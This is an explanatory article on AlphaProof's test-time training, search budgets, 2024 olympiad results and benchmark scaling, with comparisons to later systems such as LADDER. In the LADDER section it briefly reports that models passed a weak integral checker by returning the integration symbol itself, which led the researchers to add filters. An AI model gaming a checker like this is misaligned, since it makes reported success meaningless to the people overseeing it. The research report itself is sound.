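The 2.5 million training steps are harder to interpret, because it would be odd for a single problem to receive more than twice as many steps as all of main training. The figure could be an upper limit that few runs reached, or a running total that includes the million steps of main training. Which one it is is unclear from the supplement.

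### How the search budget grows

The search budget starts small and grows with each failure so that, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, the system solves the easy problems early and doesn't waste time on impossible ones. After k failures, the number of simulations is

$$\min(16{,}000,\; 250 \times 1.17^k)$$

in main training and

$$\min(16{,}000,\; 125 \times 2^k)$$

in test-time training, if the maximum stays the same. The two schedules diverge quickly:

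| Failures so far | Main training | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 125 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 750 | 16,000 |
| 15 | 2,635 | 16,000 |
| 27 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

At test time, a statement reaches the maximum budget of 16,000 simulations after seven failures, because 125 × 2⁷ = 16,000. In main training this takes 27 failures, since the budget after 26 is about 14,800. The seven failed attempts at test time use 15,875 simulations in total, compared with about 100,500 for the 27 in main training.

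Suppose a statement needs exactly 1,000 simulations. (Real searches are random, so they have no such sharp threshold.) The test-time schedule fails with 125, 250 and 500 simulations and succeeds on the fourth attempt, with 1,000, for a total of 1,875. The main-training schedule fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth attempt, for a total of about 5,600.

The slow schedule still makes sense for main training, which had to cover 80 million statements, many of them false, too hard or badly translated. The network also kept improving for weeks, so a statement it couldn't solve in the first week might take only a few hundred simulations in the third, and waiting was worthwhile. A test-time run lasts only days, and one of its statements matters more than all the others.

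If AlphaProof's rule for sampling extra tactics has the form described earlier, the first state gets a second batch of six after about 2,150 visits, a third after 6,840 and a fourth after 13,400. Even the maximum search of 16,000 simulations therefore tries at most 24 tactics as the first step of a proof. The first five attempts in the test-time schedule, from 125 to 2,000 simulations, try at most six each. Most of the extra search explores what follows those few first steps, so changing the first steps themselves depends on training.

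### Where the effort goes

The matchmaker also uses the four selection weights to select which statement to try next. Chen and Jiang explain that it favours "interesting" statements, which are either unsolved or solved by the prover only some of the time. The supplement has a separate class for undecided statements, with a tenth of the weight, so not every unsolved statement can count as interesting.

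The two descriptions fit together if the trust count is the number of results the matchmaker needs before it classifies a statement. New statements and those with mixed results would then count as interesting. A statement with five failed attempts at test time (eight in main training) and no proof or disproof would drop to undecided. One proved in each of the prover's last 12 attempts would count as fully proved. This is a guess based on the names of the settings, but it gives each setting a function.

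This example uses an invented curriculum of 10,000 statements. It assumes that the chance of picking a statement is proportional to its weight, and the simulations per attempt in the table are also assumed. Undecided statements get the maximum number of simulations because many attempts on them have failed, while fully proved ones are solved quickly.

| Class | Statements | Weight of each | Share of attempts | Simulations per attempt | Share of all search |
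|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 1,000 | 1.0 | 71% | 500 | 7% |
| Undecided | 4,000 | 0.1 | 28% | 16,000 | 93% |
| Fully proved | 4,000 | 0.001 | 0.3% | 125 | less than 0.01% |
| Disproved | 1,000 | 0 | none | – | none |

If the matchmaker picked statements at random, half of all attempts would go to statements that the prover had already settled. The weights reduce that share to almost zero. Most attempts go to interesting statements, those at the edge of what the prover can do, which supply nearly all the new training data. But most of the computing goes to long searches on undecided statements, which the prover has so far failed to prove or disprove. The weights control only how often the prover tries a statement, and one attempt at an undecided statement takes as much computing here as 32 attempts at an interesting one.

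AlphaProof never retries a statement it has disproved, but there is a small chance it will retry one it has fully proved. Retrying proved statements could reveal whether the network has forgotten how to prove them, and it gives the search a chance to find a shorter proof.

The system would rarely attempt the target if the matchmaker treated it like any other statement. Neither Chen and Jiang nor the supplement states how often the system attempts it. In the invented curriculum, the total weight is 1,404, so the target would receive one attempt in 1,404 while it counted as interesting and one in about 14,000 once it became undecided. With a million variants in the same proportions, the second figure becomes one in 1.4 million. The system would then make about 3.5 million attempts across the whole curriculum before the target had failed seven times and reached the full search budget. The first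 five failures, while the target still counted as interesting, would take about 0.7 million of those attempts, and the last two would take about 2.8 million.

Without a rule that prioritized the target, the network could have learned enough to prove it long before the matchmaker assigned it again. DeepMind could easily have avoided this by giving the target its own weight or by reserving some provers for it. Some such rule seems likely, since the system's purpose is to prove that one statement.

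## The 2024 olympiad run

In July 2024, Google DeepMind ran AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which the organizers provided. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions by the contest's rules.

| Problem | Subject | Answer to find | Outcome |
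|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | the even integers | AlphaProof |
| 2 | number theory | only the pair (1, 1) | AlphaProof |
| 3 | combinatorics | none (proof only) | unsolved |
| 4 | geometry | none (proof only) | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | combinatorics | 3 | unsolved |
| 6 | algebra | 2 | AlphaProof |

Each problem is worth 7 points. Google DeepMind reported full marks on the four solved problems, for 28 of 42 points. Gold medals started at 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants earned one. Only five contestants solved Problem 6.

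Contestants work in two sessions of 4.5 hours, with three problems in each. The DeepMind systems took minutes on one problem and up to three days on the others, after people had translated the problems by hand. When team member Eric Wieser (2024) announced the results to Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, one of them asked which problem had taken minutes. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed to the geometry problem, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved in 19 seconds. If he was right, AlphaProof found none of its three proofs quickly.

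### How the answers got into the statements

Four of the six problems require an answer as well as a proof. DeepMind's Lean versions of these left a blank for the answer. For Problem 1, the statement was roughly "the set of all suitable numbers equals ___". Wieser confirmed this form and added that the team had used some tricks to stop AlphaProof from filling the blank with something of the wrong type.

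One can also fill a blank like this with the useless answer "the set of all suitable numbers". Lean will accept the result because both sides are the same, but an olympiad marker would give no credit for it. The answers therefore have to come from a system that can distinguish a real answer from a restatement of the problem. DeepMind used the language model Gemini for this part, which a separate group at the company developed.

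The published article, in a passage that a reader quotes in Wieser's later discussion thread, reports that Gemini guessed the right answer for all four problems, including the unsolved Problem 5. According to Gowers, whose account another reader relayed in the 2024 thread, the system then threw out many candidates by finding easy counterexamples. In Problem 1, for instance, one has to find every real number α such that

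$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is divisible by n for every positive integer n, where the brackets mean rounding down. "All integers" is a natural guess, but α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. "All even integers" survives.

AlphaProof was working on a fixed claim by the time it began its long runs. It's less clear when the system generated the variants. Jason Rute watched a later talk by DeepMind's David Silver and couldn't tell whether this happened before or after Gemini proposed answers.

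### Problem 6

Call a function f from rational numbers to rational numbers *aquaesulian* (an invented word, from the Roman name of Bath, the host city) if every pair of rationals x and y satisfies at least one of these equations:

$$f(x+f(y)) = f(x)+y \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(f(x)+y) = x+f(y).$$

The second equation is the first with x and y swapped. The task is to show that there is a number c such that, for every aquaesulian function, the sum f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values over all rational r, and to find the smallest such c. For f(x) = x the sum is always 0, but other aquaesulian functions give two different values, and the smallest c is 2.

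This is DeepMind's Lean statement, with shorter names and added comments:

```
theorem imo_2024_p6
    (Aq : (ℚ → ℚ) → Prop)                      -- "is aquaesulian"
    (hAq : ∀ f, Aq f ↔ ∀ x y,
        f (x + f y) = f x + y                  -- first equation
      ∨ f (f x + y) = x + f y) :               -- or second equation
    IsLeast {(c : ℤ) | ∀ f, Aq f →
        {(f r + f (-r)) | (r : ℚ)}.Finite      -- finitely many sums
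      ∧ {(f r + f (-r)) | (r : ℚ)}.ncard ≤ c}  -- at most c of them
      2 := by
  sorry
```

The translation stays close to the English but adds the condition that there are finitely many different sums. Lean's `ncard` counts the elements of a set but returns 0 for an infinite set, so without this condition a function with infinitely many different sums would be counted as having none.

The 2 near the end led some readers to suspect that people had given AlphaProof the answer. Compfiles' *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 6*, an independent Lean version, has a blank there, marked for the solver to determine. When Heather Macbeth raised the question in Wieser's thread, Buzzard replied that AlphaProof had done the hard version, and that otherwise he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

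`IsLeast` splits the problem in two. A prover must show that no aquaesulian function has three different sums, and that some aquaesulian function has two. Evan Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, handles the second part with

$$f(x) = \lfloor 2x \rfloor - x.$$

Here f(0) + f(0) = 0, while f(1/3) + f(−1/3) = −1/3 − 2/3 = −1. The function is aquaesulian because the first equation holds whenever the fractional part of 2x is at least that of 2y, and the second holds otherwise.

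The other half is harder to find but short to write down. Write x → y if the first equation holds for x and y. Every pair then satisfies x → y or y → x, and x → x always holds. The proof in Chen's notes has three steps:

1. The function never takes the same value twice. If f(a) = f(b), we can assume a → b. Then f(a) + a = f(a + f(a)) = f(a + f(b)) = f(a) + b, so a = b.
2. Let S(r) stand for the sum f(r) + f(−r). Whenever s → r, this sum is either 0 or equal to f(f(s)) − s. To see this, put x = s + f(r) and y = −r into the definition. The first equation becomes f(s + S(r)) = f(s), so S(r) = 0 by step 1. The second becomes f(f(s)) = s + S(r).
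3. Suppose a and b both give nonzero sums, and a → b. Applying step 2 to a → a and to a → b shows that S(a) and S(b) both equal f(f(a)) − a. All nonzero sums are therefore equal, and at most two values remain.

According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay on the blog Lemmata, AlphaProof's proof applies the defining equations repeatedly, which produces a very long list of cases, and settles each one without establishing any general facts about f. The essay calls this about as "low" a road as a solution could take.

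The proof of Problem 2 is closer to a human one. The problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is constant for all large enough n. The trick is to consider the number ab + 1, and Chen knew of no solution that avoids it. AlphaProof found the trick and used it much as one of the official solutions does, but it put the argument inside a needless induction. Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof starts with an induction on the number 12, proves the whole result in the base case, and then completes the induction step trivially. The reward penalizes extra tactics, but a run ends with the first proof that Lean accepts, so needless steps can remain.

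### Possible variants of Problem 6

DeepMind hasn't released a list of the variants AlphaProof trained on for these problems. The ones below are invented illustrations.

| Illustrative variant | True? | Connection to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Every aquaesulian function is injective (never takes a value twice) | yes | first step of the human proof |
| Every aquaesulian function sends 0 to 0 | yes | follows from injectivity, with x = y = 0 |
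| f(−f(x)) = −x for every x | yes | a lemma in some human solutions |
| If the first equation holds for all x and y, every sum f(r) + f(−r) is 0 | yes | the same problem without the "or" |
| The smallest c is 1 | no | refuting it takes a function with two sums |

The false variant in the last row may be the most useful, because to disprove it AlphaProof has to construct a function like Chen's, which is half of the proof it needs. The claim that the smallest c is 3 is also false, but no example function can refute it. Refuting it requires proving that 2 is enough, which is the other half of the proof. Quick counterexamples could therefore have removed 0 and 1 from Gemini's list of candidate answers, but not 3 or anything larger.

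The first three rows are variants a mathematician would try. If the Lemmata essay describes AlphaProof's proof correctly, they are probably not what helped, since the finished proof doesn't use injectivity or any similar property. Practice at applying the equations and closing off cases fits the proof better, and many kinds of variant would have provided that.

### What outsiders made of "self-generated variations"

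For more than a year, DeepMind's only written account of this training was one sentence in its announcement, describing how AlphaProof reinforced proofs of "self-generated variations" of the contest problems until it found a full solution. Some readers missed it, and the day after the announcement Rute was still asking what AlphaProof did for three days and whether it was simply searching one giant tree.

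Rute soon came to think the training was the important part, because it lets attempts share what they learn without giving up variety. Researchers already knew that several smaller searches do better than one huge one, and that running two different methods for an hour each often beats running the better one for two hours. If such searches all train one network, they can use different goals and settings and still pool their results.

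In the other thread, Rute gave an example of wasted search. A language model will often propose `intro n` and then `intro m`, which are the same step with different variable names, and a search that follows both repeats the work. Rute thought the search might give the duplicate a low value, and training could then teach the network that preference. But AlphaProof's policy learns from finished proofs, so it would pick up the preference only indirectly, from whichever form those proofs used.

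DeepMind added few details, and these came from a podcast interview in which Kohli gave examples of variants that restrict the same claim to fewer numbers. Kohli didn't tie the examples to particular problems, but such variants could plausibly have helped with the ones AlphaProof solved.

In Problem 1, raising α by 2 raises the sum by n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n, so this doesn't change whether n divides the sum. Shifts by 2 can move any non-integer α to a number between −1 and 1. A variant restricted to that range therefore covers most of the problem, and a prover that has practised on it only has to find the shift.

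In Problem 2, if b = 1, the two numbers are aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. The key quantity ab + 1, which is hard to think of in the general problem, equals a + 1 here, so it appears in the statement of the special case. When n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1. When n is even, it is at most 2. The sequence of greatest common divisors can therefore become constant only if a = 1.

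According to Rute, Kohli also said that earlier approaches couldn't have solved these problems even with months of computing. Rute took this as a sign that training on variants was the main advance. This is weak evidence, because AlphaProof also differed from earlier provers in other ways, especially its weeks of main training on millions of problems. Isolating the effect of the variants would require comparing two runs from the same trained network, one that trains on variants and one that uses the same amount of compute to search without them. Rute hoped that DeepMind's paper would include such tests.

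### The two combinatorics problems

In Problem 5, a snail called Turbo has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no two monsters share a column. Each time Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top and starts again, remembering what he has seen. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he gets across, which is 3.

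A child can follow this problem, but it is awkward to express in Lean. The formal statement has to define a strategy as a function that takes everything Turbo has learned so far and returns his next path, and then define what it means for a strategy to guarantee success. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, DeepMind's team needed more than a day to write the statement, and AlphaProof then made no progress on it. The essay leaves open whether Gemini ever guessed the correct answer, 3, but the published article confirms that it did, so AlphaProof apparently failed to prove the correct claim.

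Training on smaller grids may teach a prover a method that is hopeless on the full grid, even though they seem like obvious variants because Chen shows that the answer is 3 for every grid of this shape with at least four rows. With four rows and three columns, there are only six ways to place the two monsters, so a prover could simply check them all. When someone suggested simulating the game, Wieser made the related point that a simulation can suggest a strategy but proves nothing unless it covers every possible arrangement.

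Problem 3 concerns a sequence in which, after some arbitrary starting numbers, each term counts how often the previous term has appeared so far. The task is to prove that the terms in every second position eventually repeat in a cycle. The DeepMind team thought AlphaProof might be close to an intermediate result worth one point and let it run for an extra day, without success. The point would have raised the total to 29, the gold threshold.

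Both statements can be proved in Lean. Myers completed a proof for Problem 5 in November 2024 and one for Problem 3 in December. The Problem 5 proof was longer than any olympiad proof then in Mathlib's archive or the Compfiles collection, and the Problem 3 proof was even longer. Myers writes Lean for people to read, so AlphaProof might have found shorter proofs. Even so, the proofs for these two problems were probably much longer than the three it did find.

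### Was it worth a silver medal?

Within minutes of the announcement, Buzzard questioned whether a system could claim a silver medal if it took three days on one problem. He added that students would also have solved far more with that much time. Wieser joked that there were probably other requirements for a medal, such as being human and under 20, and that Google was 25. Buzzard did not dispute the technical result, which he said was far ahead of earlier systems.

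Gowers, who had marked the solutions, also had reservations about how long AlphaProof took. Scientific American reported that it needed more than 60 hours on some problems, while the students had nine hours for the whole contest. Gowers said the result was still well beyond what earlier automatic provers could do, and that the times would probably come down as the system became more efficient.

Hours are a poor measure for comparing AlphaProof with students. DeepMind could have shortened the run by using more chips, at least until the training updates, which must run in sequence, became the bottleneck. Students have no equivalent way to finish faster. The three days therefore don't show how efficient AlphaProof was, and neither would a three-hour run on more hardware. But the time limit is part of what makes an olympiad hard, so the three days do count against reading "silver-medal standard"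 literally.

The other complaint was that people had translated the problems into Lean. *AlphaProof and the IMO* concedes this weakness, but argues that translation can improve separately and that mathematicians would happily write statements by hand in exchange for a superhuman prover. This seems right for Problem 6, where the Lean version follows the English almost phrase by phrase and adds no hints. For Problem 5, however, people had to decide how to represent a strategy, which is part of understanding the problem. AlphaProof earned no points on that problem, so the help didn't inflate its score.

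Neither objection applied to experimental language models from Google and OpenAI in July 2025. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and they finished within the two 4.5-hour sessions. Each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The company Harmonic also solved five, with proofs in Lean, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* notes that such systems still needed the questions rewritten for them.

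The 2025 IMO problems were a poor test of whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using Chen's difficulty ratings. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the one no system solved was rated 50. Problem 6 from 2024, which AlphaProof solved, was rated 40.

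## What more compute bought on the benchmarks

The 2024 olympiad had only five problems for AlphaProof to attempt. In November 2025, Hubert and colleagues published its success rates on two much larger sets of old contest problems. They tested search alone at two levels of compute and test-time reinforcement learning at two higher levels, and broke the results down by subject.

### Two sets of old contest problems

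The first set, formal-imo, consists of past non-geometry olympiad problems stated in Lean. According to Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, people at Google wrote some of the statements and adapted others from miniF2F and Mathlib's archive. Myers (2025), in *formal-imo (discussion)*, noticed that a 2012 problem about a guessing game against a liar had only a placeholder for its statement. Eric Wieser replied that the team had decided writing a correct version wasn't worth the time.

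The team took each problem's subject from the olympiad's website where available and otherwise asked experts. These labels are rough. Myers recalled that one problem on the 2019 shortlist was classed as geometry for a while before the selection committee moved it to combinatorics, and that a label can depend on how many good problems the committee has in each subject.

The second set comes from PutnamBench (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 640 problems from the Putnam contest for undergraduates. Its creators formalized the problems by hand, taking about 25 minutes per problem in each proof language. When they released it, GPT-4 could prove one of the 640 in Lean. Hubert and colleagues call their set "putnam-test", and it appears to be about 30% of the full collection. For example, their geometry solve rates with test-time training are consistent with 6 and 7 problems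 out of 20, while the full collection had 68 geometry problems.

About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench stores the answer separately, so a prover can either be given it or have to find it. Judging by the Putnam proofs that Hubert and colleagues print, AlphaProof was given the answers. One problem is to find which values the sum of squares x₀² + x₁² + … can take when the x's are positive and add up to A. The Lean statement includes the answer, which is every number strictly between 0 and A². The olympiad statements in formal-imo include their answers too, so neither benchmark tests the guessing of answers, which Gemini did for the 2024 contest.

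All of these problems are old, and solutions in English are easy to find. Tsoukalas and colleagues found no existing formal proofs of the problems in their benchmark, but acknowledge that a model may have learned from informal proofs. Learning from them could have raised AlphaProof's scores at every level of compute.

### Success rates at four levels of compute

Hubert and colleagues give these rates, with compute measured per problem:

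| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Training, 50 TPU-days | Training, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
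| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The three steps between columns multiply compute by 360, 100 and 10. The next table gives the gain from each step in percentage points and, in brackets, the average gain per tenfold increase in compute.

| Subject | More search (× 360) | From search to training (× 100) | More training (× 10) |
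|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | +8.3 (3.2) | +14.8 (7.4) | +4.7 (4.7) |
| Olympiad combinatorics | +2.3 (0.9) | +4.1 (2.1) | +2.7 (2.7) |
| Olympiad number theory | +22.7 (8.9) | +9.0 (4.5) | +5.4 (5.4) |
| Putnam algebra | +14.3 (5.6) | +7.5 (3.8) | +12.8 (12.8) |
| Putnam analysis | +2.9 (1.1) | +8.8 (4.4) | +12.5 (12.5) |
| Putnam geometry | +35.2 (13.8) | −9.5 (−4.8) | +5.0 (5.0) |
| Putnam linear algebra | +0.2 (0.1) | +11.1 (5.6) | +11.1 (11.1) |
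| Putnam number theory | +12.3 (4.8) | +18.1 (9.1) | +9.1 (9.1) |

Extra compute helped most in number theory and least in olympiad combinatorics. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the share of olympiad number theory problems left unsolved fell from 61% to 24%. In combinatorics, it fell only from 89% to 80%, even with 360,000 times as much compute.

The results show no general sign of a plateau. In every Putnam subject except geometry, the last tenfold increase in compute raised the solve rate by at least as much as the average tenfold increase before it. Some of these gains amount to very few problems, though. The Putnam linear algebra rates fit 3, 3, 5 and 7 problems out of 18, so each gain of 11.1 points is two more proofs.

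A tenfold increase also takes a lot of compute at this end of the scale. The first step takes half a TPU-day per problem and raised the olympiad number theory score by 22.7 points, while the last takes 450 TPU-days per problem and raised it by 5.4 points.

Olympiad combinatorics is the extreme case, with solve rates that correspond to 13 of 74 problems at 50 TPU-days of test-time training per problem and 15 at 500. If every run on the 61 problems unsolved at the smaller budget used its full allowance, the larger budget took 27,450 extra TPU-days and produced two more proofs. Kripner and Straka put AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning at 80,000 TPU-days, so those two proofs may have taken about a third as much compute as training the general prover. At 500 TPU-days each, 160 problems would use as much compute as the main training.

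### Cheaper provers on the same problems

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof solved 56.1% of Putnam problems overall with 500 TPU-days per problem, while ByteDance's prover solved 87.9% with 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem. The paper describes AlphaProof's figure as covering the full benchmark, but it probably covers only the smaller test set. The comparison is therefore approximate, though the gap in solve rates is too large to be explained by the different problem sets.

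Later systems also solve more problems when given more compute. In a January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), Aleph Prover solves 500 of 672 Putnam problems with a spending limit of $100 per problem, 637 at $400 and 668 at $1,400. By October 2026, *h1* (2026) had reported proofs of all 672 at an average of $18 to $21 each, depending on how one counts the final reruns.

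A score of 672 was possible only after some of the Lean statements were corrected. No amount of compute lets a prover prove a false statement, so errors in the statements may have limited AlphaProof's scores too. The limit must have been high, since Aleph Prover had already solved all but four problems in January.

### The drop in Putnam geometry

The Putnam geometry result looks wrong. Search alone solved 39.5% of the problems, but test-time training solved only 30.0% with 100 times as much compute.

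The most likely explanation is a copying error, because the same row also has 39.5% under number theory. Without the 39.5% for geometry, both the drop and the jump from 4.3%, by far the largest gain in the results, would disappear. If the true rate were anywhere between 4.3% and 30%, geometry would follow the same pattern as the other subjects.

If the figure is correct, the drop could be due to chance. On a set of 20 problems, 39.5% is 7.9 problems and 30.0% is 6. Several of the search rates don't correspond to whole numbers of problems, presumably because they are averages over repeated runs. Another hint that results vary between runs comes from a reader in Wieser's discussion thread, who noticed that a chart in the published article marks Problem 2 from 2024 as unsolved, although AlphaProof proved it for the contest.

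Test-time training could also be worse than search on a few problems. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a slightly updated AlphaProof used about 0.05 TPU-hours for 1,000 simulations. At that rate, 12 TPU-hours allows about 240,000 simulations. If the benchmark runs put all of these into one search tree, they could have found proofs that need a very large search, whereas attempts during test-time training probably stop at 16,000 simulations.

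Poor variants are another possible explanation. Lean's library had limited support for geometry when Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote their statements, which may have made good variants harder to write. Training on bad ones could have made the network less suited to the target problem. This is all conjecture, and a list of the geometry problems each run solved would help test it.

### Was it the training or the extra compute?

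Going from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days gives AlphaProof 100 times as much compute and also adds training on variants. The published results don't include search alone at 50 TPU-days, so they don't show how much each change contributed. At the compute per search given in *Formal Conjectures*, 50 TPU-days would be enough for about 1,500 searches of 16,000 simulations each, without any training on variants.

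One can make a crude guess at what those searches would have achieved. Chen and colleagues found that the number of Putnam problems their system solved rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Suppose AlphaProof's search did the same, continuing at its average rate between 2 TPU-minutes and 12 TPU-hours:

| Subject | Search at 50 TPU-days, extrapolated | Training at 50 TPU-days, measured |
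|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 60% | 67.9% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 15% | 17.6% |
| Olympiad number theory | 79% | 70.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 52% | 48.7% |
| Putnam analysis | 45% | 51.8% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 17% | 27.8% |
| Putnam number theory | 49% | 57.6% |

Training does better than search in five of the seven subjects (geometry is excluded because its entry is doubtful). A line through two points is weak evidence, and the gains from search may well level off, since a fixed network keeps generating the same kinds of tactics. But the published results don't rule out that search alone would have done as well in olympiad number theory.

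Direct evidence from other systems is mixed. *Aristotle* (2025) describes the prover Harmonic used in the 2025 olympiad. After retraining on its own attempts at a problem and at lemmas generated for that problem, the prover solved difficult problems that the original model had missed with the same search budget. The paper gives no success rates for this comparison, and the search budget doesn't appear to include the compute used for retraining.

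By contrast, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that sampling beat test-time training in code generation, where a program had to be correct and faster than a reference version. At matched compute, test-time training succeeded on 30.6% of tasks. A single sample from the model without test-time training succeeded 53.3% of the time, and the best of 16 samples succeeded 99.9% of the time.

That is a serious reason not to assume that training always beats sampling, but the tasks were easy for the original model. When half the attempts succeed, there is little reason to train. Test-time training is more useful when thousands of attempts would fail, and DeepMind used it on problems of that kind.

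### Was it the variants?

Even a fair comparison between search and training would leave open whether the variants mattered. To find out, one would start several runs from the same main-trained network, on the same targets and with the same total compute, including the cost of writing the variants. The runs would differ only in what the network practises on:

- nothing, so that all the compute goes into search;
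- the target alone;
- the target and unrelated statements of similar difficulty;
- the target and its variants.

The unrelated statements are an important control. If they helped as much as the variants did, the benefit would come from extra practice in general, and DeepMind would not have needed to generate millions of variants for each target.

AlphaProof's policy learns only from successful attempts, so training on the target problem alone would amount to search with some wasted updates. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) does train on attempts at a single problem, but this works better when some unsuccessful attempts score higher than others, and Lean gives every failed proof the same result.

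Nobody appears to have published this experiment for AlphaProof. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes whole proofs in Lean, and 3,323 machine-translated problems that were hard for earlier provers. In each round, the model attempted every problem eight times, then trained on its correct proofs of the problems it solved at most half the time.

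In most runs, a second copy of the model, called the generator, also wrote one practice statement per round for each unsolved problem. Bailey and colleagues compared the runs by the number of outputs the models generated.

| Practice besides the targets | Generator | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 59.5% by the end of the run |
| Unrelated theorems | trained to write hard but solvable statements | no improvement |
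| Variants of unsolved targets | fixed | more than with no extra practice |
| Variants of unsolved targets | trained to write hard but solvable statements | more again, with an estimated limit of 65.5% |
| Variants of unsolved targets | also trained to write relevant, clear statements | the most, with an estimated limit of 67.1% |

The most informative comparison is between unrelated theorems and variants. Both generators learned from the same reward for difficulty, but only the one that saw the unsolved targets helped to solve more of them, even though the other produced plenty of difficult problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar result for programming, where training on chains of easy, medium and hard problems derived from one another worked better on the medium and hard problems than training on unrelated problems of the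 same difficulty.

Bailey and colleagues state that DeepMind used a fixed Gemini model to write AlphaProof's variants, which supports the earlier inference that AlphaProof's generator didn't learn during a run. In their experiment, a fixed generator helped by at most about six percentage points. As the prover mastered the kinds of statements the generator tended to write, fewer were left to learn from, and training became more like training on the targets alone.

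The model also trained on more of a target's variants as it got closer to solving that target. We would expect this if the variants were helping, but a prover that was improving in general would also solve more variants and more targets at about the same time, so the comparison between runs is better evidence that the variants help.

These results may understate how much variants helped AlphaProof. Even the run without variants could learn from the easier problems among its 3,323 targets. Each target also received only one variant per round, at most a few hundred over the whole run, while AlphaProof had far more. But AlphaProof's main training had already covered some 80 million statements, so it may have had less to gain from new practice problems.

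## Later systems that train on a single problem

AlphaProof's test-time training needed a strong prover, a proof checker and a lot of compute. In 2025 and 2026, other groups trained models on single problems with less compute, mostly outside formal proof. They made different choices about what the model trains on, what earns a reward and what the system keeps from one attempt to the next.

### Easier integrals

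In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) taught language models to solve hard integrals by practising on easier ones. Integration suits this approach because a computer can check an answer numerically even when the answer is hard to find.

The model first lists ways to change an integral, such as lowering an exponent or nesting one function inside another. For each integral, a program picks three to five of these changes at random and asks the model for ten variants at once. Simply asking for easier versions had produced repetitive results, so the prompts also told the model to think like Euler or like Gauss. The process then repeats on the variants themselves, which gives a tree up to three levels deep. The paper's example of one path down such a tree is

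$$\int\!\frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int\!\frac{x^2}{x^4+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int\!\frac{1}{x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int\!\frac{1}{x^2}\,dx.$$

The first step makes the problem harder, although each integral is meant to be easier than the one before. The original denominator is (x² + 1)², so the fraction simplifies to 1/(x² + 1) and the answer is arctan x. The first variant has a much longer answer, with logarithms and two arctangents. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than their parents. In one experiment, about 8% were so hard that a symbolic solver needed more than five seconds. Such variants earn no reward, so they waste compute without teaching the model anything false.

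To check an answer F for the integral of f, the program picks five random points between −10 and 10 and takes an interval [a, b] of length 0.1 around each. It compares F(b) − F(a) with a numerical estimate of the integral of f from a to b, and accepts F if the two agree to within 1% on all five intervals. This is much weaker than Lean's check, since an answer that was 0.5% too large everywhere would pass. The models also got past the check by returning the integration symbol itself, which only restates the question, so Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers.

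Their first experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters and ten training integrals, each with about 500 variants. On 100 other integrals, its score rose from 1% to 82%. When they trained the same model on only the ten originals, it never got above 3% and fell to zero within 30 training steps. The training algorithm explains part of this failure. It gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, the weight

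$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn from. So the experiment is good evidence that practice should include problems the model can sometimes solve. It is weaker evidence for variants in particular, because ten problems is also a tiny training set, and there was no comparison with 5,000 unrelated integrals of mixed difficulty.

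Simonds and Yoshiyama tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the 20-question 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee. The model scored 50% initially and 73% after training on 9,000 variants of questions from earlier years. They then used test-time training on the questions it still got wrong. For each question, they trained the model on about 800 variants for up to 100 steps, then restored its earlier weights. The model solved three or four more questions this way, after 3 to 30 steps each, which raised its score to 90%.

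At this stage the rewards come from the variants alone. The target integral isn't in the training set, and the model attempts it only as a test of whether the training has worked. AlphaProof, by contrast, seems to have had the target problem in its curriculum from the start.

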